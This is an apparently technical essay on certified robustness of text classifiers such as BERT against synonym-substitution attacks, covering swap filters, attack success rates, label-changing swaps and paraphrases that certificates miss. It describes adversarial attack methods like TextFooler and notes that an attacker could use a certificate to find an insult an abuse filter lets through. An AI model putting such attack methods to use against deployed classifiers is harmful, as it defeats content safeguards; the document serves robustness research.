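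The filter's effect also depends on which two texts it compares. An attack changes one word at a time, and if each new version only has to resemble the previous one, the text can drift far from the original. Hauser and colleagues report that TextFooler worked this way in their tests. Its success rate on AG News was 85% with the sentence filter and 89% without it, so the filter hardly mattered. When they compared each version with the original text at the same threshold, the rate fell to 25%. (Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as already comparing with the original, so the behaviour may differ between versions of the software.)

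Grammar checkers miss many of the errors that word swaps introduce. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News items in which the grammar checker LanguageTool found no errors, and changed verbs to forms that are always wrong. They altered an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item. It found nothing wrong with "IBM to hires even more new workers".

Another filter uses a language model to estimate how probable a text is, and rejects swaps that make it much less probable. This can catch a word that doesn't fit its surroundings. But it is unlikely to reject "bad" as a substitute for "good", because "the film was bad" is about as ordinary as "the film was good".

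### What stricter thresholds achieve

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to tighten TextFooler's filters. They first asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and used the answers to raise the minimum word cosine from 0.5 to 0.9. They then generated altered texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99, collected ratings for 100 texts at each, and chose 0.98. They also rejected any swap that introduced an error LanguageTool could detect.

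The table shows results for attacks on BERT classifiers. Meaning ratings run from 1 to 5. No ratings were collected for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference.

| | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original filters | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | |
| Meaning rating, strict filters | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | |
| Attack success, original filters | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% |
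| Attack success, strict filters | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Strict, without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Strict, without the sentence filter | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Strict, without the word filter | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% |

Removing the word threshold restores most of the attack's success. The grammar checker has very little effect. In one film review, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", while the strict version changed it to "clever traits".

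Swaps with an average rating of 4 can still include bad ones. The strict filters let some through because a high word threshold favours inflected forms, and LanguageTool misses many of the errors these cause. Chiang and Lee show a news item in which the strict attack changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed".

Hauser and colleagues object that the new thresholds also discard swaps that people accept. When readers rated single swaps, they were more likely to accept those with high word cosine or sentence similarity, but they also accepted some with lower scores. This objection is fair for the word threshold but weaker for the sentence threshold. Hauser and colleagues plot scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder, while Morris and colleagues chose 0.98 for an encoder based on BERT, and the same number may be stricter for one encoder than for the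 other.

Both teams conclude that BERT withstands most synonym attacks once the swaps have to be reasonable. They disagree more about the thresholds than about this conclusion. Hauser and colleagues tried milder thresholds of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, always comparing with the original text. TextFooler then succeeded on 7.5% of AG News items and 11.1% of Yelp reviews.

A filter that discards good synonyms is a bigger problem for a certificate than for an attack. An attack without those synonyms may underestimate how fragile the classifier is. When they are missing from a substitution set, the certificate gives no guarantee for sentences that contain them, and certified accuracy does not reflect this omission.

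### Why a whole-sentence filter does not fit a certificate

Certificates over substitution sets need the allowed set to be a product, meaning that the substitute at each position can be chosen independently of the others. A filter applied to the finished sentence violates this requirement, because whether a substitute is allowed at one position then depends on the words chosen at the others.

Take the sentence "The clown booted the pail", where "kicked" may replace "booted" and "bucket" may replace "pail":

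| | pail | bucket |
|---|---|---|
| **The clown booted the…** | original | same meaning |
| **The clown kicked the…** | same meaning | he died |

Swapping in "kicked" or "bucket" alone is fine, but together they produce "The clown kicked the bucket", an idiom for dying. A filter on meaning should remove that sentence and keep the other three of the four combinations. No pair of word lists gives exactly those three, because the lists allow every combination of their words. Keeping both words allows the idiom, and removing either one also removes a good sentence.

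Idioms are rare, but gradual drift in meaning has the same effect. Suppose a filter requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and each of two swaps lowers the similarity by 0.015. Either swap alone gives 0.985 and passes, but the two together give 0.97 and fail. In a long review, such a filter might allow any one of thirty swaps but reject most combinations of them.

A filter that tests swaps one at a time can also reject words that are correct together. In "the film drags", changing only the noun gives "the films drags" and changing only the verb gives "the film drag". Both are ungrammatical, so the filter would reject both words, even though changing them together gives the correct "the films drag".

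Certifying every combination of substitutes and then applying the sentence filter would be sound, but it would gain nothing because the proof would still have to succeed for the sentences that the filter removes. Filtering first and then certifying the remaining sentences one by one is not feasible, because a long review has far too many possible versions.

### Judging each swap against the original sentence

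The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues applied its language model to the text as altered so far, so changing one word could allow or forbid a change to another. Jia and colleagues call the result a "hard-to-define attack surface". They made three changes to get a set they could certify:

- They judge each substitute in the original sentence, with every other word unchanged, and allow only one swap per position.
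- They use a faster language model, which can take in six words on each side of the swap instead of one.
- They apply the language model only at test time, and train the classifier on the unfiltered lists.

If $N(x_i)$ holds the original word and its embedding neighbours, the filtered substitution set is

$$S(x,i) = \{w \in N(x_i) : \log P(x \text{ with } w \text{ at } i) \ge \log P(x) - 5\},$$

where $P$ is the language model's probability for the 13-word window around position $i$. The set depends on the sentence, but the list at one position does not depend on the swaps made at the others. The allowed set is therefore a product again. The filter is also cheap, because a review with 33 replaceable words and eight neighbours for each needs only 264 checks.

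The limit of 5 is lenient because, with natural logarithms, it lets a swap make the wording up to about 148 times less probable. The limit is also relative to the original, so a sentence that is already odd has less probability to lose. This may be why the typo "how the did it" could become "how the am it".

The filter never tests two swaps together. Given "the clown booted the pail", it would test "kicked the pail" and "booted the bucket" separately. If both passed, the certificate would also have to cover "the clown kicked the bucket", which can mean that the clown died. In one of the reviews that Jia and colleagues print, "a creepy guy" became "a terrifying buddy". The language model had scored "a terrifying guy" and "a creepy buddy", but not the combination.

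Jia and colleagues train on the unfiltered lists so that the classifier becomes robust to more swaps and doesn't specialise in the swaps that pass one language model's filter. But this also trains the classifier to ignore swaps that the filter would remove from the certified set, including any that change the correct label.

The filter also makes the guarantee harder to inspect. A reader can check whether a certificate covers a given sentence by looking up the words in fixed lists, but filtered lists also require the language model that Jia and colleagues used, because filtering with another model may leave different words.

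*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) builds its substitution lists in the same way, with the same limit of 5 on the drop in log-likelihood. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* uses a similar approach for training against attacks. It applies its filter to single swaps in the original sentence, then allows combinations up to a fixed number of swaps.

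### Filters in certificates from 2025 and 2026

Some recent certificates use no contextual filter. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) defines the allowed set as every combination of substitutes from the words' nearest-neighbour lists. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), a method that bounds how sharply a classifier's output can change as the word vectors move, uses the same definition. Both papers present this definition as a way to keep the meaning consistent, but they check a substitute only by its distance from the original word.

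Bouri and colleagues take up to eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in what they call the GloVe embedding space. Ordinary GloVe vectors would bring back the problem with antonyms. Bouri and colleagues may mean the counter-fitted vectors, since they cite Jia and colleagues for the setting, but the description is ambiguous.

CluCERT filters whole sentences, but only among the random copies used in the vote. Wang and colleagues found that grouping these copies by meaning raised the average number of certified word changes from 1.51 to 1.58 on short film reviews and from 3.38 to 3.51 on AG News.

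Their theorem probably does not apply to this filtered vote. The proof assumes that two inputs produce the same altered copy if they differ only at positions the random process hides. This is true if the replacements depend only on the words left visible. But a synonym from WordNet depends on the hidden word, so hiding "good" might produce "nice" where hiding "awful" produces "terrible". The similarity filter also depends on the hidden words, because it compares each copy with the input it came from. The theorem includes a factor for how stable the replacements are, but that factor is at most 1, so it can only tighten the bound.

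A language model can also propose substitutes in context. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) describes giving the model RoBERTa the sentence with a gap, followed by a second sentence that contains the original word, to avoid suggestions that fit the gap but mean something else. The suggestions improved, but in a considerable number of cases they were still antonyms or had the wrong grammatical form.

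Current language models would probably make fewer of these mistakes than RoBERTa, which dates from 2019. One of them could check each substitute by placing it in the original sentence. This would take a few hundred judgements for a typical review, and the allowed set would still be a product of the per-word lists. The check should remove many wrong senses and wrong word forms. It would still miss combinations such as "kicked the bucket", unless the model also checked pairs of swaps and, whenever a pair failed, removed one of the two words from its list.

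## What does the certificate mean when a covered swap changes the correct label?

It means that the classifier is certain to make a mistake. Write $c(x')$ for the correct label of a sentence $x'$, so that $c(x) = y$ for the input itself. Suppose the allowed set $B(x)$ contains a sentence $x^*$ whose correct label is not $y$. The certificate states that $f(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in $B(x)$, and $x^*$ is in $B(x)$, so

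$$f(x^*) = y \neq c(x^*).$$

The certificate proves that the classifier is wrong on $x^*$ and on every other sentence in the set whose correct label has changed. A classifier without a certificate might get some of these sentences right.

The argument works for any method of certification. With randomized smoothing, the voted classifier makes the guaranteed error, and this guarantee holds with the same statistical confidence as the certificate. If the certificate requires only that $f(x') = f(x)$, not that the label is correct, the classifier still makes at least one error, possibly on $x$, because $x$ and $x^*$ have different correct labels but get the same one.

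Label-changing swaps also limit the certified accuracy of a good classifier. If 30% of the test inputs have a sentence in their allowed sets whose correct label differs from the original's, a classifier that makes no mistakes has a certified accuracy of at most 70%. A classifier that scores higher must certify some of that 30%, and it mislabels at least one sentence in the allowed set of each one it certifies.

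One objection is that the "correct" label could mean the correct label of the original text. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three ways to judge a prediction on an altered input: against the prediction on the original, the correct label of the original, or the correct label of the altered input. The second makes sense if we want to recover what the writer of a corrupted text meant. If a reviewer wrote "the film was good" and someone changed "good" to "bad", "positive" is still the right answer by that standard. But a classifier that outputs "positive" for the altered review also outputs it for a reviewer who wrote "the film was bad" and meant it, because the input is the same.

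Diochnos and colleagues recommend the third comparison. They point out that all three agree if the classifier is right about the original and no allowed change alters the correct label, a condition they call "truth proximity". A certificate settles the first two comparisons but covers the third only by assuming this condition. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) gives a practical reason researchers avoid the third comparison: they usually have no labels for altered inputs.

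### Odd sentences, changed meanings and changed labels

Many bad swaps do not guarantee an error. Some of the altered reviews in Jia and colleagues' appendix only break the grammar. In one, a disappointed viewer who would recommend another film "over this one any day" now recommends it "finished this one any day". Nobody would write that, so the certificate doesn't need to cover it. But the review is still negative, and a certificate would correctly require the classifier to label it negative.

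Other swaps change the meaning but not the correct label. In a favourable review of a film about a production of *Macbeth*, "shot on a small budget" becomes "murdered on a tiny budget", and "the play's ancient curse" becomes "the toy's old curse". A reader would be puzzled but would still see that the reviewer liked the film. Covering these swaps is harmless in a certificate for sentiment, but it would be false to describe the certificate as a guarantee about sentences with the same meaning.

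The guaranteed error arises when the label changes. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *CLINE*, give the example of a "creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller", which one swap turns into a satisfying one. BERT labelled both versions negative. That was an ordinary mistake, which more training might correct. If "satisfying" were on the list for "unsatisfying", a certificate for the original sentence would make the mistake compulsory. (Counter-fitting makes this particular entry unlikely.)

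Sometimes a swap leaves a text with no correct label, as when "the film was good" becomes a remark about a cinema building. If the classifier must still choose between "positive" and "negative", it makes little sense to count its choice as an error.

### The same swap in two tasks

In the *Macbeth* review, the attack also replaced "actors" with "actresses". The swap doesn't change whether the reviewer liked the film, but in natural language inference it can change whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis). In an invented example, the premise "Two actors are rehearsing on a stage" entails the hypothesis "Two actors are on a stage" but not "Two actresses are on a stage". If the language-model filter allowed this swap, certifying the original pair as entailment would guarantee that the model mislabels the swapped pair.

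*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) builds a test set from replacements like this. Each hypothesis is an SNLI premise with one word or short noun phrase changed, and three online workers checked each pair. Of the 8,193 pairs in the final set, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral, meaning that the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. The set shows that a single replacement can clearly change the label. Its proportions don't measure how often swaps do so, because Glockner and colleagues mostly set out to create contradictions. People got an estimated 94.1% of the new pairs right, compared with 87.7% for SNLI.

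The correct label after a swap depends on how the two words are related. "A couple drinking wine" leaves open whether the couple are drinking champagne, a narrower term than wine. A man holding a saxophone is not holding an electric guitar, a sibling term (another member of the same category). The table shows the same rules applied to the premise "A couple drinking wine", with only the hypothesis changing.

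| Swap in the hypothesis | New word is | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| wine → alcohol | broader | entailment | entailment |
| wine → champagne | narrower | entailment | neutral |
| wine → lemonade | a sibling | entailment | contradiction |
| champagne → wine | broader | neutral | entailment |
| lemonade → beverages | broader | contradiction | entailment |

A broader word is safe in the first row because the premise entails the original hypothesis, which in turn entails the vaguer one. In the last two rows, a broader word changes the label. Negation reverses the direction of entailment. If nobody is drinking alcohol, then nobody is drinking wine, but somebody may be drinking water. So a list that admits only broader words is not safe for this task either. A safe list would have to depend on the label and the structure of the sentence.

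The contradictions also depend on the SNLI annotators' assumption that both sentences describe the same event. Under this convention, "The president visited Alabama" contradicts "The president visited Mississippi". Glockner and colleagues contrast it with an older convention, under which the pair would be neutral because the president could have visited both states. Under either convention, replacing one state with the other makes an entailment no longer hold.

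For SNLI, Jia and colleagues let the attacker change only the hypothesis. This rules out some label changes, such as when "champagne" in the premise is replaced with the broader word "wine" and the premise no longer entails a hypothesis about champagne. But it also rules out harmless matching changes to both sentences. Replacing "actors" with "actresses" in both would preserve the entailment, while replacing it only in the hypothesis does not.

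Jia and colleagues' best certified accuracy was 72.7% on SNLI and 74.2% on IMDB film reviews. A loose swap is much more likely to cause a guaranteed error in the SNLI certificates, but SNLI hypotheses are short, so each has fewer words to swap. Jia and colleagues did not count the label-changing sentences in each allowed set, so we can't tell which dataset's certificates contain more errors.

Word-vector similarity is a poor way to keep sibling terms out. Glockner and colleagues grouped their contradictions by the GloVe cosine similarity of the two words and found some above 0.9. Decomposable Attention, a small network, got 46.2% of the contradictions right when the similarity was between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 20.2% when it was above 0.9. That result is from 2018, but Jia and colleagues certified their own version of the same network. Counter-fitted vectors should do better on listed opposites,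 though Mrkšić and colleagues found that "dinner" and "breakfast" were still too close after counter-fitting. Swapping those two words would hardly matter in a film review.

### Excessive invariance in images

Researchers working on image classifiers encountered this problem earlier. A classifier is excessively invariant if its output stays the same when the correct answer changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing a network's internal activations. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) then tested a certified classifier.

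The classifier recognized handwritten digits and had a certified accuracy of 87% when every pixel could change by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test images, Tramèr and colleagues found the closest training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the test image within that limit. They then asked people which digit each altered image showed. For 37 of the images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The classifier kept the original label for 96 of the 100 images and agreed with the people on only 63. When one of the researchers altered 50 images by hand, people saw a new digit in 88%, and the classifier agreed with the people on 12%.

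The proof at the start of this section predicts about these numbers. The certified classifier keeps the old label, so it is wrong roughly as often as people change theirs. Tramèr and colleagues found no fault in the certificate's mathematics but concluded that it did not ensure 87% accuracy against changes of that size.

The classifiers trained for robustness also did worse than an ordinary network with no defence on the automatically altered images to which people gave a new label. The ordinary network gave the new label 51% of the time, while five robust networks, some of them designed to resist other kinds of change, gave it between 8% and 27% of the time. Networks trained to withstand changes of 0.2 also did worse than the ordinary network on label-changing images with larger changes, of 0.3 or more.

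Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal these errors. A network can be robust over too wide a range and still fit its data, as long as no two examples with different labels fall within that range of each other. A test set is unlikely to contain two long reviews that differ only by listed swaps and have opposite labels, so a classifier can misclassify one review in every such pair without losing test accuracy.

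Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a perfect measure of distance, one that always places inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels, is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a measure could classify a new input by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Synonym lists that never change the correct label are still possible, such as lists that contain only the original word. But the result suggests that we cannot build lists that exclude every label-changing sentence and include every label-preserving one without first solving the task.

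### Does it happen with synonyms?

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, ran the closest experiment for text. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with the random synonym replacements that Ye and colleagues use in their certification method, SAFER. They then tried two attacks on the trained models. The synonym attack tried to change the prediction with swaps that should preserve the label. The antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite from WordNet and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same. The table shows the results for BERT on MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference.

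| Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T (training on successful attacks) | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced (triplet version) | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER training made BERT much less sensitive to synonyms and somewhat less to antonyms. The antonym attack's success rate rose from 55.9% to 67.2% for RoBERTa and from 69.9% to 72.1% for BERT on SNLI. Smaller training batches made the models more resistant to synonyms and more vulnerable to antonyms, which supports a link between the two effects. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem.

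The absolute rates are an imperfect measure because an antonym does not always change the correct label. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the premise says "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun". Replacing "great" with "bad" does not affect whether the speaker is suggesting outdoor activities, so a model that keeps its answer is right, but the attack still counts as a success. The increase after SAFER training is better evidence than the starting rate because Chen and colleagues used the same kind of attack on every model.

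The synonym lists may have made the effect larger. Chen and colleagues describe them as GloVe neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. If they did not counter-fit the vectors, some lists probably included opposites, and training would have directly taught the models to ignore swaps between them. Counter-fitted lists might do less harm.

Not every kind of robust training has this effect, either. A2T reduced the synonym attack's success on BERT by about 15 percentage points without increasing the antonym attack's. In *CLINE*, Wang and colleagues tested FreeLB, which trains a model on small shifts of its word vectors. They used test inputs that people had edited slightly to change the correct label. With FreeLB, BERT's accuracy on these inputs fell by 2.1 points for film reviews and 1.6 for SNLI, and RoBERTa's fell by less than a point. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained small sentiment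 classifiers with IBP, using tiny boxes around the word vectors, and got mixed results. On reviews that combine praise and criticism, one type of network's accuracy fell from 47% to 29%. On negated reviews, such as "this movie is not bad", another type's accuracy rose from 38% to 50%.

Together, these experiments suggest that robust training can make a text classifier less sensitive to label-changing edits, usually by a few percentage points. The problem is milder than in the image experiments. But these rates come from attacks on models, and most of those attacks used edits that the training never included. When a certificate covers a sentence whose correct label has changed, the model always misclassifies that sentence.

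Balanced training can counteract the effect by moving a sentence's internal representation closer to those of versions with synonyms swapped in and further from those of versions with antonyms. As the table shows, this made BERT much more sensitive to antonyms, but the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as after SAFER training.

A certificate can also require a model to respond to changes. *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (Welbl, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used IBP to prove that a model never becomes more confident when someone deletes words from the input. Ordinary models rarely meet this modest requirement. For a fifth of the SNLI test set, Welbl and colleagues could delete at least 78% of the premise's words without lowering the model's confidence. They could verify the property for 2.8% of test inputs with standard training and 18.4% with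 IBP training. A matching certificate for antonyms would require the prediction to change for every sentence in a second list. Someone would first have to check that each sentence on that list has a different correct label from the original, because WordNet's antonyms don't guarantee this, as the weather example shows.

### Is it safer to cover too much?

A defender of loose synonym lists could reasonably call the extra coverage a safety margin when the added sentences are ungrammatical or odd. Spammers don't care about grammar, so it is useful for a classifier to still label a message like "how the am it" correctly. A certificate that covers such sentences protects against more attacks than one limited to good English.

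Requiring the margin still lowers accuracy on unaltered text. When Jia and colleagues trained for certificates, that accuracy fell from 89% to 81% for their IMDB network and from 83% to 79% for a simple SNLI model. The trained models fitted even their training data poorly, and they suggest that the allowed swaps may add a lot of noise. They did not measure the effect of bad swaps separately from the effects of good swaps and of IBP's loose bounds.

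The reply fails for sentences whose correct label changes, because the extra coverage consists of guaranteed errors. Suppose a filter for abusive comments has a certificate for a harmless comment, and one of the covered swaps turns the comment into an insult. The filter is then guaranteed to let the insult through, and an attacker could use the certificate to find it. This is especially serious for certificates that allow any replacement word, because they cover far more insults than certificates limited to a synonym list.

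Removing a wrong synonym from the list after certification does not fix the classifier. If we certify "the film was good" with "bad" on the list and then remove "bad", the certificate still holds for the shorter list, but the classifier still outputs "positive" for "the film was bad". We have to remove "bad" before training, and even then the classifier may get that sentence wrong, since the certificate would not guarantee the correct label for it.

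A higher score doesn't show that the margin is safe either. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that label the points of a network, such as papers linked by citations, while an attacker adds or removes links. They generated artificial networks from known probabilities, so they could calculate when a change in the links made a different label more likely than the original. Every classifier they tested often kept its old answer after such a change. They call this over-robustness, and it accounted for a considerable part of the robustness that standard tests measured.

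They also point out that a classifier that always gives the same output passes every standard robustness test on the inputs it labels correctly. In sentiment analysis, a program that always prints "positive" would have a valid certificate for every positive review, whatever words the synonym lists contained. On a test set that is half positive, its certified accuracy would be 50%, and adding "terrible" to the list for "good" would not lower it.

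The hard cases are sentences on which readers disagree. If half of them think "the film was passable" is praise, the sentence has no single correct label, and the proof of an error doesn't apply. A certificate that covers it guarantees only that the classifier gives it the same label as the original review. That may be acceptable for film reviews, where little depends on the answer. In natural language inference, readers may disagree about whether one statement follows from another, and guaranteeing one label regardless could hide the distinction the task is meant to test.

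## Which natural paraphrases does the certificate leave out?

Even if every bad substitute were removed, so that every covered sentence kept its label, the certificate would still cover only rewordings that change single words and leave everything else in place.

For the sentence "Critics at the time called it a very funny high school comedy", hypothetical synonym lists allow "reviewers" for "critics", "extremely" for "very", and "amusing" or "hilarious" for "funny". No other word has a substitute, so the allowed set contains 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, including the original. The table shows eight rewordings that an English speaker might write. All eight are still favourable, but only the first is in the allowed set.

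| Rewording | What changes | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers at the time called it a very amusing high school comedy. | Two listed words | Yes |
| Critics at the time considered it a very funny high school comedy. | A good substitute that the list lacks | No |
| Critics at the time called it an extremely funny high school comedy. | A listed word that turns "a" into "an" | No |
| Critics at the time called it a very funny secondary school comedy. | A two-word phrase | No |
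| At the time critics called it a very funny high school comedy. | Word order | No |
| It was called a very funny high school comedy by critics at the time. | Active to passive | No |
| Film critics at the time called it a very funny high school comedy. | An added word | No |
| Critics called it a very funny high school comedy. | Three words dropped | No |

Longer lists would cover some of these paraphrases. Adding "considered" to the list for "called" would cover the second sentence. Adding "an" to the list for "a" would allow "an extremely funny", but it would also double the set to 24 sentences, half of them with the wrong article.

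To cover the change of word order, the synonym list would need absurd entries: "at" as a substitute for "critics", "the" for "at", "time" for "the", and "critics" for "time". Those entries would allow 16 versions of the first four words, and 14 of them are useless, such as "at at time time". No list can produce the last three rewordings, because they have 14, 13 and 9 words, and replacing words one for one always keeps the original's 12.

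Some classifiers don't need a separate certificate for word order. One of the models that Jia and colleagues certified is a "bag of words" network, which adds up the contributions of the words and so gives the same output in any order. A certificate for such a model extends to every reordering of every covered sentence. (That includes reorderings that change the meaning, such as "the man bit the dog" for "the dog bit the man".)

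Anyone who can list other rewordings in advance can certify each one separately. The passive sentence has its own allowed set, and interval bound propagation (IBP) takes little enough computation to run on a hundred rewordings. But a rewording that nobody listed may still be outside the allowed sets of all the listed ones.

### Phrases

A list of single-word synonyms can allow unnatural substitutes for a phrase and omit natural ones. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, point out that attacks on single words turn "high school" into "tall school", when the natural substitute is "secondary school". A certificate built on the same lists would have to cover "tall school" and would leave out "secondary school".

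One attack looks up synonyms for each pair of neighbouring words before it considers the words singly. If the pair has synonyms, the attack uses those and does not replace the words individually. In one example, replacing "information technology" with "computer science" in the sentence "The strategic value of information technology is flawed" changed a news classifier's prediction from science and technology to business.

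A word-for-word certificate could cover replacing "high school" with "secondary school" if "secondary" were on the list for "high". With fixed lists, that entry would also allow "high praise" to become "secondary praise". A filter that checks each substitution in its sentence might allow the first and reject the second. Phrases that differ in both words are harder to handle. If "data" may replace "machine" and "mining" may replace "learning", the set contains "data mining" but also "data learning" and "machine mining".

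Phrase lists contain errors. Yang and colleagues give "data mining" as a replacement for "machine learning", which is a different field, and "Empire State" for "New York", which is wrong whenever the writer means the city. Multiword entries in WordNet and the Paraphrase Database don't help when substituting them changes the number of words.

### How many good substitutes are on the lists?

Even among single-word swaps, the lists leave out many that people would accept. Datasets for lexical substitution, the task of finding words that can replace a given word in a given sentence, make it possible to count these omissions. To build one such dataset, CoInCo, Kremer, Erk and colleagues (2014), in *What Substitutes Tell Us*, asked online workers to replace the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in news and fiction. Six workers saw each of 15,629 words in context and could suggest up to five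 substitutes that "would not change the meaning".

Kremer and colleagues then looked up the single-word suggestions in WordNet. Only 9.4% were synonyms of the original word in any of its senses. Another 9.8% were broader terms and 10.5% were narrower ones. Another 68.9% were in WordNet but had none of these relations to the original word. The share of synonyms was highest for verbs, at 12.5%, and lowest for nouns, at 7.7%. The workers also supplied 11,337 substitutes of more than one word, although the instructions had asked for single words where possible.

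Many of the unlinked suggestions depend on the sentence. In two passages, "charge" means a person in someone's care. Workers suggested "protégé" for a gentleman's young charge, but "underling" and "subordinate" for the charges of a commander on a ship's bridge. No dictionary sense separates the two uses. Workers' mistakes explain little of the gap, since a hand check of ten common words found only 38 errors among 1,398 substitutes.

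The 9.4% figure depends on a generous standard for substitutes. In *Swords*, Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) asked up to ten people per substitute whether they would consider using it if they had written the sentence. They counted a substitute as acceptable if more than half said yes, and 75.7% of the CoInCo substitutes they tested failed. This cut-off is strict. As replacements for "straightforward" in "her straightforward honesty", "open" and "blunt" each got exactly 50% and so failed. WordNet may do better on the acceptable substitutes, because obvious synonyms are more likely both to be in a dictionary and to appeal to readers.

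People also miss good substitutes. Nobody in CoInCo offered "extraordinarily" for "very" in "It's very reassuring", but 80% of people shown the word accepted it. Lee and colleagues therefore added candidates from Roget's Thesaurus. The combined pool, SWORDS, covers 1,132 words in context, with an average of 4.1 acceptable substitutes for each. The thesaurus contains 78.5% of these substitutes, and the CoInCo workers had thought of 57.5%. Both shares would be lower against a complete list, because the pool lacks some good substitutes, such as "precinct" for "zone", which the language model GPT-3 produced.

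The thesaurus gets this coverage by listing many candidates, about 56 per word based on the published counts, of which about three were acceptable. A certificate over the whole entry would also have to cover the other 53. Many of those would leave the sentiment label unchanged, but the candidates for "straightforward" in the sentence about honesty include "manifest", "level" and "laid on the line".

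The effect of gaps in the lists compounds with each swap, just as the effect of bad entries does. If each list contains a share $r$ of the good substitutes, and someone rewords a sentence by replacing $k$ words with good substitutes chosen at random, the chance that the result is in the allowed set is about $r^k$. For three swaps, the chance is 48% with $r = 0.785$, as for the thesaurus, and about 1 in 1,200 with $r = 0.094$, as for WordNet's synonyms in CoInCo. These figures assume that the gaps are independent. People also prefer some substitutes to others, so a list that has the popular ones will include more of their rewordings than this calculation predicts.

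Neither team tested counter-fitted neighbours, so these datasets don't yet show how many acceptable substitutes the lists behind the best-known certificates include. A list capped at eight neighbours could hold all of the four or so acceptable substitutes, but some words have no neighbours at all. The comparison would be easy to make because Jia and colleagues published their neighbour file, SWORDS is public, and Robin Jia co-wrote both papers. The main complication is that SWORDS stores dictionary forms, such as "run" for "ran".

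Language models were already better than a printed thesaurus at choosing which words to list. Lee and colleagues scored each system's top ten suggestions from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, ignoring suggestions that nobody had rated. The thesaurus in its default order scored 12.0, GPT-3 scored 34.6, and a second group of human judges scored 48.8. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so current models would probably do better.

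### Does robustness to synonyms carry over?

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska give "an enjoyable thriller" as an example of a missing paraphrase for "the movie was good". They attribute such omissions to the statistics of language. Rare words and constructions are common when taken together, so a synonym list built around one sentence will miss most of them.

They propose a different requirement, "semantic robustness". Someone chooses a linguistic rule, such as negating the opinion in a review, and uses it to generate new texts that still belong to the task. The new texts may differ from the original in length, structure and even correct label. If $p$ is the model's performance on the task and $p'$ its performance on the generated texts, the model is robust to the rule when

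$$\mathbb{E}[p'] \ge p - \tau$$

for a small tolerance $\tau$. This covers far more kinds of change than a substitution certificate, but it is a condition on an average. A model can satisfy it and still fail on particular sentences.

The omissions would matter less if training for certificates also helped a classifier handle unfamiliar wording. An experiment by La Malfa and Kwiatkowska with small IBP-trained classifiers bears on this, and its results were mixed. They generated the test reviews from templates. One negation template produces sentences like "This horror movie is not very bad", labelled positive. The others combine praise with criticism or use sarcasm. Each figure below is the average accuracy of 20 networks, and guessing would get about 50%. "Box" is how far the IBP box extends from each coordinate of the word vectors.

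| Test | Network | Normal training | IBP, box 0.001 | IBP, box 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Fully connected | 40% | 39% | 42% |
| Negation | Convolutional | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| Mixed sentiment | Fully connected | 47% | 29% | 28% |
| Mixed sentiment | Convolutional | 48% | 54% | 45% |
| Sarcasm | Fully connected | 51% | 43% | 44% |
| Sarcasm | Convolutional | 48% | 64% | 17% |

They repeated the tests on sentences that other researchers had collected. They mark four of the 12 total comparisons as statistically significant. Three favour normal training, and one, negation with convolutional networks, favours IBP. The 64% for sarcasm is not a reliable gain, because the standard deviation across networks was 40 percentage points.

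This is weak evidence about synonym certificates. The networks had three layers and about 40,000 parameters, and they read only 25 words. The embedding is about 3.17 across, so a box that extends 0.01 from a word probably contains no other word. The experiment tests a side effect of IBP training, and a network trained on real substitution sets might behave differently. The tests of negation, mixed opinions and sarcasm also use harder sentences rather than paraphrases of the training reviews, so a classifier could fail on all of them while handling every ordinary rewording of a plain review.

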